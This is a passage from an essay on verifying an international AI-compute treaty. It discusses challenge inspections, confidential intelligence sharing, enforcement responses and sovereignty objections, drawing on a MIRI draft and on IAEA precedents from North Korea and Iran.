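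Repeated false alarms could make members reluctant to approve new inspections, including justified ones. They also give the accused state a reason to complain of harassment, and Harack and colleagues warn that states could abuse challenge inspections to visit places for unrelated reasons. But some false alarms are unavoidable. If each suspected site has a 10 percent chance of containing hidden compute, ten inspections will all find nothing 35 percent of the time. Members could ask the agency to record a probability with every request, then compare those probabilities with the results to judge whether it is careless or unlucky.

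### Sharing evidence without exposing the source

A state that reveals how it found a hidden site may lose the source. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. It affects whistleblowers and spies most directly, but a rival can also learn from a sharp satellite image what to hide next time.

The MIRI draft creates an office to receive intelligence in confidence, but it also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese site would therefore go to China. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but a detailed report can reveal who wrote it even if it is unsigned. To keep tips confidential, negotiators would have to let the office withhold them from the accused state.

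The IAEA already uses tips from national intelligence agencies, which help inspectors decide where to look but can't guarantee them access. In 1992, the IAEA's own samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, while American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The samples gave the IAEA grounds for an inspection that didn't depend on American intelligence. The agency demanded a special inspection and showed the images to its governing board in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

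Secrecy made the evidence against Iran harder to test. By 2008 the IAEA had received documents from member states about suspected weapons work, but it wasn't allowed to give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the material fabricated. An accused state can't properly answer evidence it can't see, which makes it harder for inspectors to rule out forgery.

An agency could avoid some of this by giving inspectors only a location, which they could check against the chip register, sales records and commercial satellite images. Harack and colleagues also suggest comparing two states' secret data inside a jointly controlled computer. One state would enter its official map of the power grid, the other its own estimate, and the computer would report only whether the two conflicted. They warn that carefully chosen entries could still reveal where the grid is vulnerable or what the other side's spies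 know.

### Responding to suspected cheating

If the Executive Council finds a violation, the draft allows it to order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Individual members could respond without the council's permission by imposing trade restrictions, freezing assets or appealing to the UN Security Council. If those measures failed or time was short, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data center. They would have to publish their reasons, and the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out makes the threat more credible and helps to prevent its misuse. But these terms also let one nuclear power decide, while the council is deadlocked, that its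 evidence justifies attacking another.

Some responses are less violent but affect only known chips. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that need regularly renewed digital licenses to run at full speed, and Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each side disable the other's data centers. These could deter a state that has a lot of declared compute to lose, but they wouldn't shut down a hidden site.

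### Sovereignty, business and military secrets

Opponents can object that no country should let foreigners search its buildings on a day's notice. Supporters usually reply that states have accepted intrusive inspections when their rivals did too, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles. That reply is weaker for other countries under the MIRI draft, because they would have to admit inspectors without the veto that the two largest powers would have.

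Businesses would have to reveal what they buy and where they keep it, and owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues reply that owners could still use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do, and that the rules would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring, but think an unregulated race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. People who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to accept that risk.

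Military secrecy may be the hardest objection to answer. Armed forces that depend on AI won't want a rival to know where all their chips are, because the rival could use that information to choose targets. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security forces to attack. A refusal to admit inspectors therefore doesn't prove that a state is hiding weapons or chips.

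The MIRI draft would put all clusters above 16 H100e in declared buildings, and might require that inspectors be able to reach them from an international airport within 12 hours. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that armed forces could keep some chips in sealed shipping containers at secret locations. Both sides would inspect a container before its owner moved it into hiding, and sensors would report on its seals and activity from then on. If the signal stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring the container back. Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative, partly because a rival might locate a container by setting off a small earthquake and seeing when its sensors reacted.

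Containers would protect military secrets better, but they would make undeclared compute harder to find. If an agency discovered chips at an unlisted site, the owner could say they belonged to a registered container. Inspectors could check the container's seal only by visiting, which would reveal the location the arrangement was meant to protect.
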